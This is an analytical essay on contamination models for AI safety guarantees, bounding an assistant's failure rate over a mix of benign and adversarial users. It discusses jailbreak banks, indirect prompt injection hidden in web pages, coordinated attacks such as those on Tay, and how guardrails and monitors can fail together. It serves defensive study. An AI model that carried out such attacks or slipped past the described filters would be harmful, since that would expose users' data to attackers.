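# Contamination models for AI guarantees: mostly benign users with an adversarial fraction

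## Huber's mixture model and guarantees about users

In robust statistics, a contamination model is the assumption that most of a population follows a pattern that an analyst knows or can sample, while a small share may do anything. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard version in 1964 to handle bad measurements. The assumption also fits the users of a deployed AI model, because most want ordinary help and a few want to make the model fail. An analyst can use it to bound how often the AI model fails across both groups combined.

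Suppose a company builds a chat assistant for its customers. Before launch, it tests the assistant on 3,000 ordinary requests and finds that it never gives away another customer's data. If the requests are a random sample of ordinary use, the company can be 95% confident that the assistant leaks data on at most 1 ordinary request in 1,000, because an assistant with a higher leak rate would pass 3,000 independent tests less than 5% of the time (0.999^3000 is just under 0.05). The company then opens the assistant to everyone, and some of the new users deliberately try to extract other people's data with wording that no ordinary customer would think of. The 3,000 tests provide no evidence about how the assistant will respond to those requests.

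Microsoft ran into this with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in 2016. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company said it had conducted extensive user studies with diverse groups before the launch and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Within 24 hours of the launch, a subset of users had mounted a coordinated attack and exploited a vulnerability.

### The four parts of a guarantee

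A guarantee about a model consists of a population of inputs, a failure event, an upper bound on the failure probability, and a level of confidence in that bound. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn at random from the population causes the failure event. For the company's assistant, the population is ordinary customer requests, the failure event is a leak of another customer's data, the bound is 0.001 and the confidence is 95%. The bound applies to future requests, and the confidence is below 100% because the test sample may contain a smaller share of difficult requests than the population does.

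*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee with all four parts. A guardrail is a filter that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or allows them. The guardrail in this paper is a general-purpose language model acting on written instructions. The population is malicious inputs like those in the calibration data (the labelled examples used to check the filter). The failure event is a missed attack, the operator picks the bound α, and the confidence level is 90%. By the paper's formula, a set of instructions fixed in advance must catch all of 22 malicious examples to support a bound of 10%. One of the paper's procedures compares 20 candidate sets of instructions, and the best of 20 may look good by luck. That procedure therefore splits the 10% chance of error allowed by the confidence level among the candidates,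 so a candidate must catch all of 51 examples to support the same bound.

Setting a stricter bound α can reduce missed attacks but block more benign inputs. With one judge model and one set of prompt-injection data, the adaptive search method at α = 0.10 missed 2% of attacks on fresh test data and let through 58% of benign inputs. At α = 0.30, it missed 20% of attacks and let through 86% of benign inputs.

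Guarantees differ mainly in the population they cover. An average-case guarantee bounds the probability of failure for a draw from one particular distribution. A worst-case guarantee must hold for every input or every user strategy, including one chosen with full knowledge of the model's weaknesses.

Adding adversarial prompts to a test set does not turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying language models, pairs ordinary requests with adversarial contexts from a bank of jailbreak personas and instructions, which are designed to get past a model's safety training. For each of five models, it reports with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test are risky. That rate is severe, but it is still an average over one bank of attacks, and an attacker with a trick not in the bank could do better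 or worse.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks that a user spreads over several turns of a conversation, proves a worst-case result. Under the assumptions of its model, a monitor that never errs brings the failure probability to zero for every malicious type of user and every attacker.

Machine-learning researchers have already looked for a compromise between average-case and worst-case training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes the first as "accurate, yet brittle" and the second as "robust, yet conservative". *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) asks that a classifier be right on all but a small proportion ρ of the possible disturbances to an input, which keeps a few very rare disturbances from determining the whole design. These disturbances are changes to a single input, such as noise in an image. A contamination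 model applies a similar idea to a population, where the small proportion consists of whole inputs or users.

### Huber's problem and his mixture

Huber's own subject was measurement. An astronomer who measures the same angle many times wants the centre of the distribution that the readings come from, called the location parameter. Classical theory assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), which makes the mean of the readings the best estimate. Real errors match the bell curve only approximately. Huber (2002) recalled in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that the American statistician John Tukey was apparently the first to recognise how badly seemingly minor mismatches affect some standard methods. Tukey worried less about gross mismatches, because an analyst with a large sample will notice them.

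A small mismatch between the assumed and actual error distributions can make the mean much less precise. If errors come from a mixture in which 99% have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10, the variance of a single reading is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. The 1% with the larger spread therefore nearly doubles the variance of the mean.

Ten readings illustrate the effect: 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10, and so is their median, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values in order. If a clerk types 112 in place of 12, the mean rises to 20, which is larger than nine of the ten readings. If the clerk types 1,012 instead, the mean rises to 110. A single error can move the mean by any amount, because the mean moves by a tenth of the error. The median stays at 10 in both cases because the wrong value is still the largest in the list,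 so the fifth and sixth values don't change. The clerk would have to mistype five of the ten readings to move the median without limit.

When the errors are normal, the median needs about 57% more readings than the mean to reach the same precision in large samples. Huber wanted an estimator that lost less precision than the median with normal errors and remained reliable when some errors were contaminated. In his 1964 paper on estimating a location parameter, he supposed that the errors follow the distribution (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution and ε is the known share of errors drawn from an unknown contaminating distribution H. He then looked for the estimator whose large-sample variance is smallest when H is the most damaging symmetric distribution.

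His answer is to choose the centre T that minimises the sum of ρ(x − T) over all readings x, with

ρ(t) = t²/2 when |t| < k, and ρ(t) = k|t| − k²/2 otherwise.

Small deviations count by their square, as they do for the mean. Large ones count by their absolute size, as they do for the median, which limits the influence of extreme readings. The cut-off k between small and large deviations depends on ε. With no contamination, k is infinite and the estimator is the mean. As ε approaches 1, k shrinks to zero and the estimator becomes the median. With k = 1.5, the ten readings above give an estimate of 10 with or without the clerk's error. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid.

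Nothing in the mixture requires a bell curve. Later writers allow any distribution P in its place and any distribution Q for the contamination, as *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) does, and write the contaminated population as

P<sub>ε</sub> = (1 − ε)P + εQ.

Each item drawn from this population comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise, independently of the rest of the sample. *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, also describes stronger forms of contamination in which an adversary inspects the sample before corrupting it.

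### From bad data to hostile users

For a deployed model, P is the benign distribution, the inputs from users who are not trying to make the model fail. Q is the adversarial distribution, the inputs from users who are trying to make it fail or to misuse it, and ε is the adversarial fraction. Huber wanted to learn about P despite bad data, so Q was a nuisance to him. In the same way, the astronomer wants to know the angle and would delete the clerk's slips if she could find them. The company cannot delete its attackers like this, because its assistant answers them too, and a data leak harms a customer even if the person who caused it was atypical. A deployment guarantee therefore has to cover the model's behaviour on the whole mixture, including Q.

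This reverses the lesson of the ten readings. If we score each request 1 when the assistant fails and 0 when it does not, ten requests with one from a successful attacker give nine zeros and a one. The median is 0, which would suggest that the assistant does not fail, and trimming the outlier would discard the only failure. The mean, 0.1, is the right summary here because a failure probability is the average of such scores over the population.

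The two uses also differ in how much contamination they allow. Bahng and Zhang give the standard argument that nobody can reliably estimate the mean of an arbitrary distribution once half the sample is corrupt, because the sample would look the same if the genuine and planted data were swapped. Learning from contaminated data is subject to that limit, but a bound on failures over a mixture can be stated for any ε from 0 to 1 and gets harder to meet as ε grows.

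At ε = 0 the mixture is P, and the guarantee covers the average case for benign users, like the company's guarantee before launch. At ε = 1 the mixture is Q. Since Q is arbitrary, it may put all its weight on the input that most often makes the model fail, so a bound that holds for every Q must hold for that input, which is the worst case. A mixed guarantee bounds the failure probability over the whole mixture. It lies between these two cases because the worst input counts only with weight ε.

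### Who is benign and who is adversarial

Both definitions depend on what the user is trying to do, regardless of how much harm the user intends or whether the attempt works. Someone who tries to break the assistant and gives up after two feeble attempts is adversarial. A customer who accidentally triggers a data leak is benign, and the leak counts toward the benign failure rate.

Curious testers are the most common source of doubt about who counts as adversarial. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed dozens of people who try to make language models fail, an activity known as red teaming, which they describe as "limit-seeking" and "non-malicious". Such a person means no harm but is still adversarial by the definition above, because they want the model to fail. This classification seems right for a guarantee, because testers search for failures and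 a sample of ordinary requests gives little evidence about whether they will find any.

A red-teamer hired by the company to attack its assistant sends the same kind of prompt, but it is unclear whether red-teamers belong to the population at all. A company that wants a guarantee about the public can exclude their accounts. If it includes them, they count towards ε.

Careless users are benign, even if they paste a stranger's web page into the assistant without reading it. But if the page hides instructions meant to hijack the model, a benign user has unknowingly sent an adversarial request. Some of the malicious examples that Jawad and colleagues use are of this type, with an instruction injected into otherwise benign outside material. Similarly, a stolen account's history contains requests from both its benign owner and the thief. An adversarial fraction is therefore hard to interpret unless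 we know whether it counts people, accounts or requests. *Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (2025) classifies by request, treating a malicious user who sends a benign prompt as benign at that stage.

Sometimes the text of a message does not show whether its sender is benign or adversarial. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its language model Claude to behave, gives the example of a question about the tactics of people who prey on children, which might come from a predator or from a worried parent. Both can use the same wording, so the same input can have positive probability under both P and Q. The document also notes that Claude typically cannot verify what users tell it about their intentions. The definitions of benign and adversarial still hold, but they describe a fact about the sender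 that the model and the company may both be unable to observe.

### How published guarantees treat the two groups

Published guarantees for deployed language models are seldom stated in terms of a Huber mixture over users. Jawad and colleagues report a missed-attack rate for malicious inputs and a pass rate for benign ones, but do not weight the two by how common each kind of input is. They also warn that a change in the mix of attacks or in the user population can invalidate their certificate. *Reflections and Fragments* similarly treats safety against malicious types separately from helpfulness to benign types.

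*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of a model that judges whether another model's outputs are safe. It comes closer in one respect, because the bound is over a single distribution of prompts and responses that may include adversarial ones. A sample from such a distribution is already a mixture, but its ε and Q are fixed at whatever the sample contained, so the certificate must be recomputed if deployment changes the distribution. In Huber's model, only ε is fixed in advance, and the bound must hold for any Q.

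Other work uses only part of this approach. The edge-cloud study assigns prior probabilities to benign and malicious users, but in a game whose players pursue their own payoffs. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) uses a version of Huber's mixture to model edits to text that a detector tries to classify as human- or machine-written. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of harmful output on one fixed prompt, so it does not involve a population of users.

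Anthropic's document contains no theorem, but it has perhaps the plainest reasoning about a mixed population of users. In it, Claude is asked to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the reply that works best as a policy for all of them. Claude should answer a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, for example, because most people who ask are curious or careful and the information gives the rest little help. Some other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one user in a million could use them to cause harm. This reasoning includes the adversarial fraction and the severity of the harm, but not a bound on the failure probability or a level of confidence. Supplying those for a deployed model mostly means using general results about mixtures, sampling and detection that were proved for other applications.

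## What a mixed guarantee promises about a deployed model

A mixed guarantee bounds the overall failure rate using the adversarial fraction, the failure rate for benign users and the failure rate on the worst input anyone could send. The bound takes only a few lines of probability to derive, but deciding whether to rely on it requires assumptions from outside the mathematics.

### Deriving the bound

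Take a single request as the unit, so that ε is the share of requests that come from adversarial users. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input may cause a failure on one occasion and not on the next. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails when it receives input x. Two summaries of f matter:

- r, the benign failure rate, is the average of f(x) over the benign distribution P.
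- s, the worst-input failure probability, is the highest value of f(x) over all inputs that a user could send.

A request comes from a benign user with probability 1 − ε and then fails with probability r, which contributes (1 − ε)r. It comes from an adversarial user with probability ε and then fails with probability q, the average of f(x) over the adversarial distribution Q, which contributes εq. The failure probability over the mixture is therefore (1 − ε)r + εq. Nobody knows q, because Q is arbitrary, but an average cannot exceed the largest of the values that go into it. So q is at most s, and

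failure probability ≤ (1 − ε)r + εs.

No smaller bound would hold for every Q. If all the adversarial users send the worst input, then q = s and the failure probability equals the bound. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for losses in general in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*. They also cover the case where losses approach an upper limit that no input reaches, so an adversary can get as close to the bound as they like but never reach it. This cannot happen with a text model that has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, because it has finitely many possible inputs and one of them must be the worst.

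The bound can also be written as r + ε(s − r). Since s is never smaller than r, the bound rises with ε, and a company that does not know ε exactly can use an upper limit instead. It can also use an upper limit for r, like the one its 3,000 launch tests gave for the case of no failures. When some tests fail, the company can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, describes as turning the count of acceptable responses into a confidence interval. If an assistant fails on 3 of 300,000 benign requests, its observed failure rate is 0.00001, but the 95% upper limit on r is about 0.000026. It would have to pass all 300,000 to support r = 0.00001 at that confidence. If the limits on r and ε each hold with 95% confidence, the chance that both hold is at least 90%.

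### The floor at ε

If some input reliably makes the model fail, then s = 1 and the bound becomes (1 − ε)r + ε. This is at least ε, however low the failure rate r is for benign users. If a company expects one request in 1,000 to be adversarial and cannot rule out a reliable attack, it cannot promise a failure probability below 0.001.

Any value of s below 1 is hard to justify. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states away from unsafe regions, gives two reasons why the method has no worst-case guarantee. The safety data are finite, while the space of possible outputs and internal states is extremely large. A state that looks safe to the learned classifier can also still lead to unsafe text. Neither reason proves that s equals 1, but anyone who states a guarantee with a smaller s has to justify that value, whereas s = 1 needs no justification.

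Evidence about individual prompts, such as the lower bounds in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, can raise the lower bound on s but can't reduce the upper bound. This is because s is at least as high as the failure probability on any prompt, including the worst one found, no matter how many good prompts are also found.

Extra layers of protection help less than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. If three filters each miss one attack in 100 and their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three once in a million tries. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that when several layers run on the same underlying language model, one adversarial prompt may make all of them fail at once. Since s describes the most damaging input, it fully reflects any weakness the layers share, even one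 that few inputs trigger.

The floor applies to what the company can promise. The true failure probability may be much lower, because many attackers are unskilled and their average success rate q may be far below s. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly notes that its impossibility result for guardrails implies no positive lower bound on average error and leaves open how likely or costly a successful attack is. Some analyses therefore estimate q instead of assuming the worst. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models a mixed stream of prompts in which benign ones never fail (r = 0) and harmful ones succeed at an estimated rate. Using a measured attack success rate instead of s = 1 gives a lower figure, but one that covers only attacks like those measured.

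### The largest tolerable adversarial fraction

Suppose the company wants a failure probability of at most δ. It needs r + ε(s − r) ≤ δ, which rearranges to

ε ≤ (δ − r)/(s − r).

The right-hand side is the largest adversarial fraction at which the guarantee still holds. If r is above δ, the guarantee fails even with no attackers. If s is below δ, every input is safe enough that the guarantee holds for any adversarial fraction.

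With r = 0.00001, s = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the largest tolerable adversarial fraction is 0.00009/0.99999, or about 9 requests in every 100,000. Perfect behaviour towards benign users (r = 0) would raise the limit only to 10 in 100,000. The table shows how the bound grows with ε for the same values of r and s.

| Adversarial fraction of requests (ε) | Bound on failure probability | Share of the bound due to adversarial requests |
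|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0% |
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 50% |
| 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.00101 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01001 | 99.9% |

At ε = 0.001, adversarial requests contribute 0.001 to the bound and benign ones contribute about 0.00001. If the company made the assistant ten times more reliable for benign users, the bound would fall by less than 1%, from 0.00101 to 0.001001. Certifying that improvement would take about 3 million benign tests without a failure. Halving ε or s would cut the bound almost in half. Benign testing is still worthwhile for the benign users' sake, but it has almost no effect on the mixed guarantee once ε is well above r.

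This arithmetic matters for proposals that borrow their safety targets from engineering. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) suggest that a regulator should set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs, and that a statistical test should then compute an upper limit on the system's failure rate. Their model is aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> per working hour. They exclude malicious attacks from the certificate, so it bounds r. If a regulator applied the 10<sup>−9</sup> limit to each request that a public chat assistant receives, and s = 1, even an assistant that never failed a benign user could meet the target only if at most one request in a billion were adversarial.

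### Four premises for relying on the bound

The inequality is a theorem. A company that opens its assistant to the public because the bound is below δ is making a longer argument, which has four further premises:

1. The sample used to measure r matches what benign users really send.
2. The true adversarial fraction is no higher than ε.
3. Failures add up, so that each one counts as the same amount of harm.
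4. An average over all requests is the right basis for the decision.

Suppose the company's test sample missed a share η of benign requests altogether, perhaps because some customers write in a language that nobody tested. The company doesn't know the failure rate on those requests, so a cautious guarantee must count them as contamination. The weight on the worst case then rises from ε to ε + (1 − ε)η. If ε and η are both 0.001, that weight roughly doubles, to 0.002, even though the fraction of attackers hasn't changed.

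The opposite mistake does much less damage. If half of all benign requests disappeared, and the assistant handled all of those perfectly, r would only double, from 0.00001 to 0.00002. In general, according to Chen and colleagues, adding arbitrary cases brings the worst possible loss into the bound, while removing easy cases only gives more weight to losses that P already contains.

Small differences in wording may also matter. Levy and Perl cite evidence that minor changes in syntax make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. Ordinary requests may be less sensitive, but the finding is a reason to distrust a sample of neatly written test prompts. A model update also makes old measurements obsolete. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* calls for re-estimating the failure probabilities from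 fresh runs whenever the developer updates or replaces the model. A company can check this premise by repeating its measurements often, so it seems the easiest of the four to maintain.

**The adversarial fraction.** When s = 1, an error in ε changes the bound by almost the same amount. If the true fraction is ten times the assumed one, the failure probability can be nearly ten times what the company promised. The bound allows for any Q, so it holds whatever attackers send, but it can fail if there are more of them than assumed. For example, an estimate of ε from a quiet trial period would have missed the coordinated attack on Tay. I expect guarantees to fail on this premise more often than on the other three, because attackers have reasons to hide and the bound depends on their number more than on anything else.

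A failure probability counts every failure equally, however much harm it does. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) acknowledges that its own guarantees don't distinguish an ordinary factual mistake from a catastrophic one. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 10 are adversarial. About 1,000 benign requests each leak one customer's record by accident, while each adversarial request extracts 10,000 records. The adversarial requests cause about 1% of the failures but about 99% of the leaked records. A company that looked only at the failure probability would spend its effort on preventing the accidents.

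The remedy is to replace f(x) with the expected harm from input x. The bound then becomes (1 − ε) times the average benign harm plus ε times the greatest possible harm, which in this example is about 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101 records per request. This works only if harm has a maximum. Here the maximum is the number of records in the database, but the harm from helping someone build a weapon has no obvious limit, and Chen and colleagues note that the worst-case loss becomes infinite when losses are unbounded. They get a finite answer by confining the contamination to a region that holds most of the data and bounding the remainder separately. That seems reasonable for uncertain product demand, but it is harder to defend for attackers, who have no reason to keep their inputs within that region.

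The average failure rate can improve without making anyone safer. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 requests a day are attacks, so ε = 0.001, and all the attacks succeed. If benign traffic doubles, ε falls to about 0.0005 and the bound nearly halves, but 100 attacks a day still succeed. A company can correct for this by reporting the expected number of failures alongside the rate.

*AgentCrypt* (2025), which designs privacy protections for AI agents that work together, rejects averages more broadly. It argues that benchmark averages are not enough for security-critical uses such as healthcare and finance, because even a perfect score gives no assurance against a query crafted with the whole security system in mind. This argument is persuasive where one successful attack does permanent damage, as when a medical record becomes public, but less so for a mistaken refund, which the company can absorb.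 An average is a sensible basis for decisions about losses that are numerous, limited and can be compensated.

### What the guarantee does not promise

Even if all four premises hold, a mixed guarantee does not ensure safety for any particular user. The benign failure rate can be 0.00001 even if the assistant fails 10% of the time for a small group that sends one in every 10,000 benign requests. Those users face a failure rate 10,000 times the average. The victim of a leak may also be a customer who has never used the assistant and is therefore not in the population.

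The guarantee also does not promise safety once an attacker is present. For a request known to be adversarial, the relevant bound is s, which may be 1. A security team that sees an attack in progress cannot rely on a figure of 0.0001, which is small mostly because of the assumption that attacks are rare.

A low failure probability does not rule out a catastrophe. At δ = 0.0001, the bound allows an average of 100 failures in a million requests, and it does not limit how severe any of them can be.

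### The same formula in decision theory

Statisticians and economists reached much the same weighted sum by asking how people should act on a probability estimate they only partly trust.

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between minimising the average risk (the expected loss) under a distribution guessed from experience and minimising the maximum risk. Their compromise is to choose the statistical procedure with the lowest average risk among those whose maximum risk stays within a set distance of the lowest achievable maximum.

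The weighted sum is closely related to this rule. Suppose a developer picks the model design with the smallest value of (1 − ε)r + εs, for some ε below 1. Any design with a lower r and the same or a lower s would have a smaller weighted sum, so no such design is available. The chosen design therefore has the best average among all designs whose s is no higher than its own. Here ε sets the relative weight of average and worst-case performance and need not be a share of anything. A company that cannot estimate ε can use the capped version without it. But if every available design has s = 1, any cap excludes either all of them or none.

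Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, applied the idea to individual choices. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. People offered $100 for a correct bet on one draw very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite.

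Ellsberg's rule scores each bet as

c × (expected payoff on the best estimate) + (1 − c) × (lowest reasonable expected payoff),

where c is the person's confidence in the estimate. If winning is worth 6 units, the best estimate is equal numbers of each colour and c is 1/4, a bet on red scores 2 and a bet on black 0.5. "Red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" scores 4, so the rule reproduces both preferences. The weight 1 − c plays the part of ε. Ellsberg's worst case, however, covers only distributions that the person considers reasonable, while Huber's Q can be anything.

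Ellsberg anticipated the complaint that this counts bad outcomes twice, since a best estimate should already include them. He replied that people who know their estimate rests on little evidence may sensibly prefer actions whose results do not depend much on it. The complaint applies less to a mixed guarantee, because its r comes from benign requests alone, so adversarial failures are counted only once.

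In Bayesian statistics, the uncertain object is the prior, the probability distribution an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, replaced a single prior π<sub>0</sub> with all priors of the form (1 − ε)π<sub>0</sub> + εq, where ε is the amount of error in π<sub>0</sub> that the analyst thinks possible. They considered arbitrary contaminations q and narrower classes, such as those that leave the prior with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, calculated how far the conclusions can vary within narrower classes of this kind.

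Restricting q is similar to lowering s by showing that attackers cannot send certain inputs, but the justification has to be different. An expert's errors aren't deliberate, so it may be fair to assume that they follow a smooth and simple pattern, whereas attackers search for whatever that assumption leaves out.

The closest match to the bound is the linear-vacuous mixture, which the statistician Peter Walley described in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) defines the value of a gamble under this mixture as 1 − ε times its expected payoff plus ε times its lowest possible payoff. If the gamble loses one unit whenever the model fails, its value is minus the bound (1 − ε)r + εs. The resulting values are coherent, which means roughly that they do not contradict one another as betting prices. This holds for every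 ε from 0 to 1, so coherence cannot help anyone choose ε.

Decision theory therefore gives the mixed guarantee limited support by showing that it can be consistent to give some weight to the worst case when part of the evidence is missing. The bound does not depend on this support, because it follows from elementary probability. None of these theories provides evidence about how many users are adversarial.

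### Whether ε measures users or caution

Another objection comes from the decision-theoretic versions, many of which use ε to describe the person making the decision. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, imagine someone who is nearly certain of a probability distribution but fears there is a chance ε that it is completely wrong. They prove that a person's preferences follow the formula if and only if the preferences satisfy seven axioms. Two contain ε, so its value is part of the description of the person's preferences. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, derive a similar formula and interpret ε as a degree of aversion to imprecision.

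On this view, a company that sets ε = 0.001 has reported its chosen level of caution. Another company with identical users could choose 0.0001 and publish a guarantee ten times stronger, and neither would have made a mistake. Even researchers who treat ε as a contamination ratio sometimes tune it. For example, Chen and colleagues discuss selecting it with validation data when they have no sample from deployment.

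The share of requests that come from adversarial users is a fact about the population, whether or not anyone knows it. The model of Gajdos and colleagues is useful here because it separates people's information from their attitude to it. The information is a set of possible distributions, and the attitude determines how far a person moves from the centre of that set towards its worst member.

In a mixed guarantee, ε belongs to the information, since it defines which mixtures are possible. Attitude would need a weight of its own. Let q<sub>0</sub> be the success rate that the company expects of typical attackers, and let w be the weight it gives to the worst case. Its cautious estimate of the failure probability is then

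(1 − ε)r + ε[(1 − w)q<sub>0</sub> + ws].

With r = 0.00001, ε = 0.001, q<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, s = 1 and w = 0.5, the estimate is 0.00061. A more cautious company could raise w without changing ε. Attackers who do better than expected can still push the failure probability above the estimate, so it is not a guarantee. Only w = 1 gives a figure that holds for every Q, and that figure does not depend on how cautious the company is.

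The reply works only if the company has evidence for its ε. Nehring (2016), an economist, criticises theories that infer everything from people's choices, because people's aversion to uncertainty about probabilities then tends to obscure the uncertainty itself. A company similarly obscures its uncertainty about ε when it picks a round number because it sounds prudent. It can then claim only that the failure probability is at most 0.00101 if at most one request in 1,000 is adversarial. Such a company would do better to publish the largest tolerable adversarial fraction, which depends on r, s and δ but requires no estimate of ε, and let others judge whether the real fraction is likely to be smaller.

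## How much freedom the model gives adversarial users

The bound (1 − ε)r + εs assumes that each request is drawn independently from the same mixture. Real attackers watch how the assistant answers, share what works and sometimes coordinate their attacks, as they did against Microsoft's chatbot Tay. How much of the guarantee still holds under these conditions depends on what attackers can see and which requests they can change.

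### What adversaries see and change

In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) classify adversaries by whether they add, remove or replace items in a sample, and by what they know when they act. An oblivious adversary must choose its changes before the sample is drawn, while an adaptive one sees the sample first. In Huber's mixture, the adversary is oblivious and only adds items. The table applies four forms of contamination to the company's assistant.

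| Form | What the adversary sees | What the adversary changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber mixture | No other requests | Adds independent draws from a fixed Q | Strangers each try a trick from the same public forum |
| Oblivious corruption | One request at a time, under a rule fixed in advance | Overwrites a share ε of requests | A compromised browser extension rewrites some customers' messages |
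| Adaptive (strong) corruption | The whole batch of requests | Overwrites any share ε of the batch | An intruder reads the day's message queue and replaces 1 message in 1,000 |
| Total-variation ball | The benign distribution, but no actual requests | Removes up to a share ε of benign requests and substitutes others | Attackers overload the sign-in page, so customers with quick questions give up and attacks take their place |

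The names vary between authors. Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination" for the strong form, whereas here it means the mixture.

The total variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of requests. It also equals the share of requests that someone would have to replace to turn one population into the other. The ball contains every population within distance ε of P. According to Blanc and Valiant, these are exactly the populations that an oblivious adversary can produce by replacing requests. The browser extension still produces a Huber mixture if it replaces requests at random, but if it chooses them by content, it can remove the easy requests and leave the hard ones.

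An adversary who chooses to replace easy requests raises the bound only slightly. If the adversary replaces only requests that never fail, all the benign failures remain, so the bound rises from (1 − ε)r + εs to r + εs. With r = 0.00001 and ε = 0.001, the increase is one in 100 million.

### What survives when attackers coordinate

A bound on a single draw holds in all four cases. Blanc and Valiant show that if an adaptive adversary corrupts a batch and someone then picks one item from it at random, an oblivious adversary with the same budget could have produced the same distribution for that item. A random request from the day's traffic therefore fails with probability at most r + εs, however closely the attackers cooperate. The expected number of failures in n requests is at most n(r + εs), because expectations add even when the failures are not independent.

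Claims about several requests at once are less robust. Blanc and Valiant give the example of an adversary who may change half of a batch of fair coin tosses. The adversary turns over the coins showing the rarer side, so that all the coins match. A coin picked at random is still equally likely to show heads or tails, but any two coins now match.

Attackers can make their attacks succeed or fail together by sharing a prompt. Suppose 100 attackers each pick a prompt, independently and at random, from a large pool in which 20% always work and the rest never do. About 20 attacks succeed, and the chance that none does is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. If the attackers all use one randomly chosen prompt instead, the expected number of successes is still 20, but either all 100 succeed (with probability 0.2) or none do, so a company that prepared for about 20 successes would be wrong either way.

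Adversarial users can also coordinate their timing. If the adversarial fraction ε averages 0.001 over a year of steady traffic, all the attacks could fall on one day and make up more than a third of that day's requests. The definition of ε therefore has to specify a time period as well as a unit.

Most attackers on a live service have seen earlier answers but not later requests. Blanc and Valiant discuss such a model, malicious noise, in which each item is adversarial with probability ε and the adversary chooses each adversarial item knowing all the earlier items. In this model, the bound (1 − ε)r + εs holds for each request regardless of what came before, because s already assumes the worst input. Learning from past answers can raise the attackers' average success rate q, but not above s.

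Analysts who learn from corrupted data can partly protect themselves against coordinated corruption. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, proved that adaptive adversaries who add items have essentially no advantage over oblivious ones if the analyst can collect a larger sample. Blanc and Valiant extended the result to adversaries who remove or replace items. Their method runs the analysis on a small random part of the data, which breaks up coordinated patterns. The sample size that guarantees this grows with the fourth power of the size of that part, so the method may require a very large sample. It also doesn't help with live traffic, because the assistant has to answer every request, not just a small random part of them.

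*Reflections and Fragments* treats fully coordinated attackers as one coalition and studies requests that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. The coalition can get what it wants even if the failure probability per request is zero, so a guarantee against such attacks has to apply to a whole conversation or a group of accounts.

### Hostile text in a benign user's request

A mixture of users describes some attacks poorly. When a benign customer asks the assistant to summarise a web page with hidden instructions for AI models (an indirect prompt injection), the request comes from the benign distribution P, but a third party has altered it. Checks on the company's users do not help, because the attacker needs no account.

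If few pages carry such text, the company can treat the altered requests as extra contamination. Let h be the share of benign requests that bring in hostile text, and t the highest failure probability on any such request. If r is the benign failure rate with clean outside text, then

failure probability ≤ (1 − ε)(r + ht) + εs.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides a starting point for estimating h. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, validated the matches, and confirmed instructions aimed at AI models on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million. An assistant that reads 50 random pages per request would read one of these pages in about 1 request in 2,500. With ε = 0.001, r = 0.00001 and t = s = 1, increasing h from 0 to 0.0004 raises the bound from 0.00101 to 0.00141.

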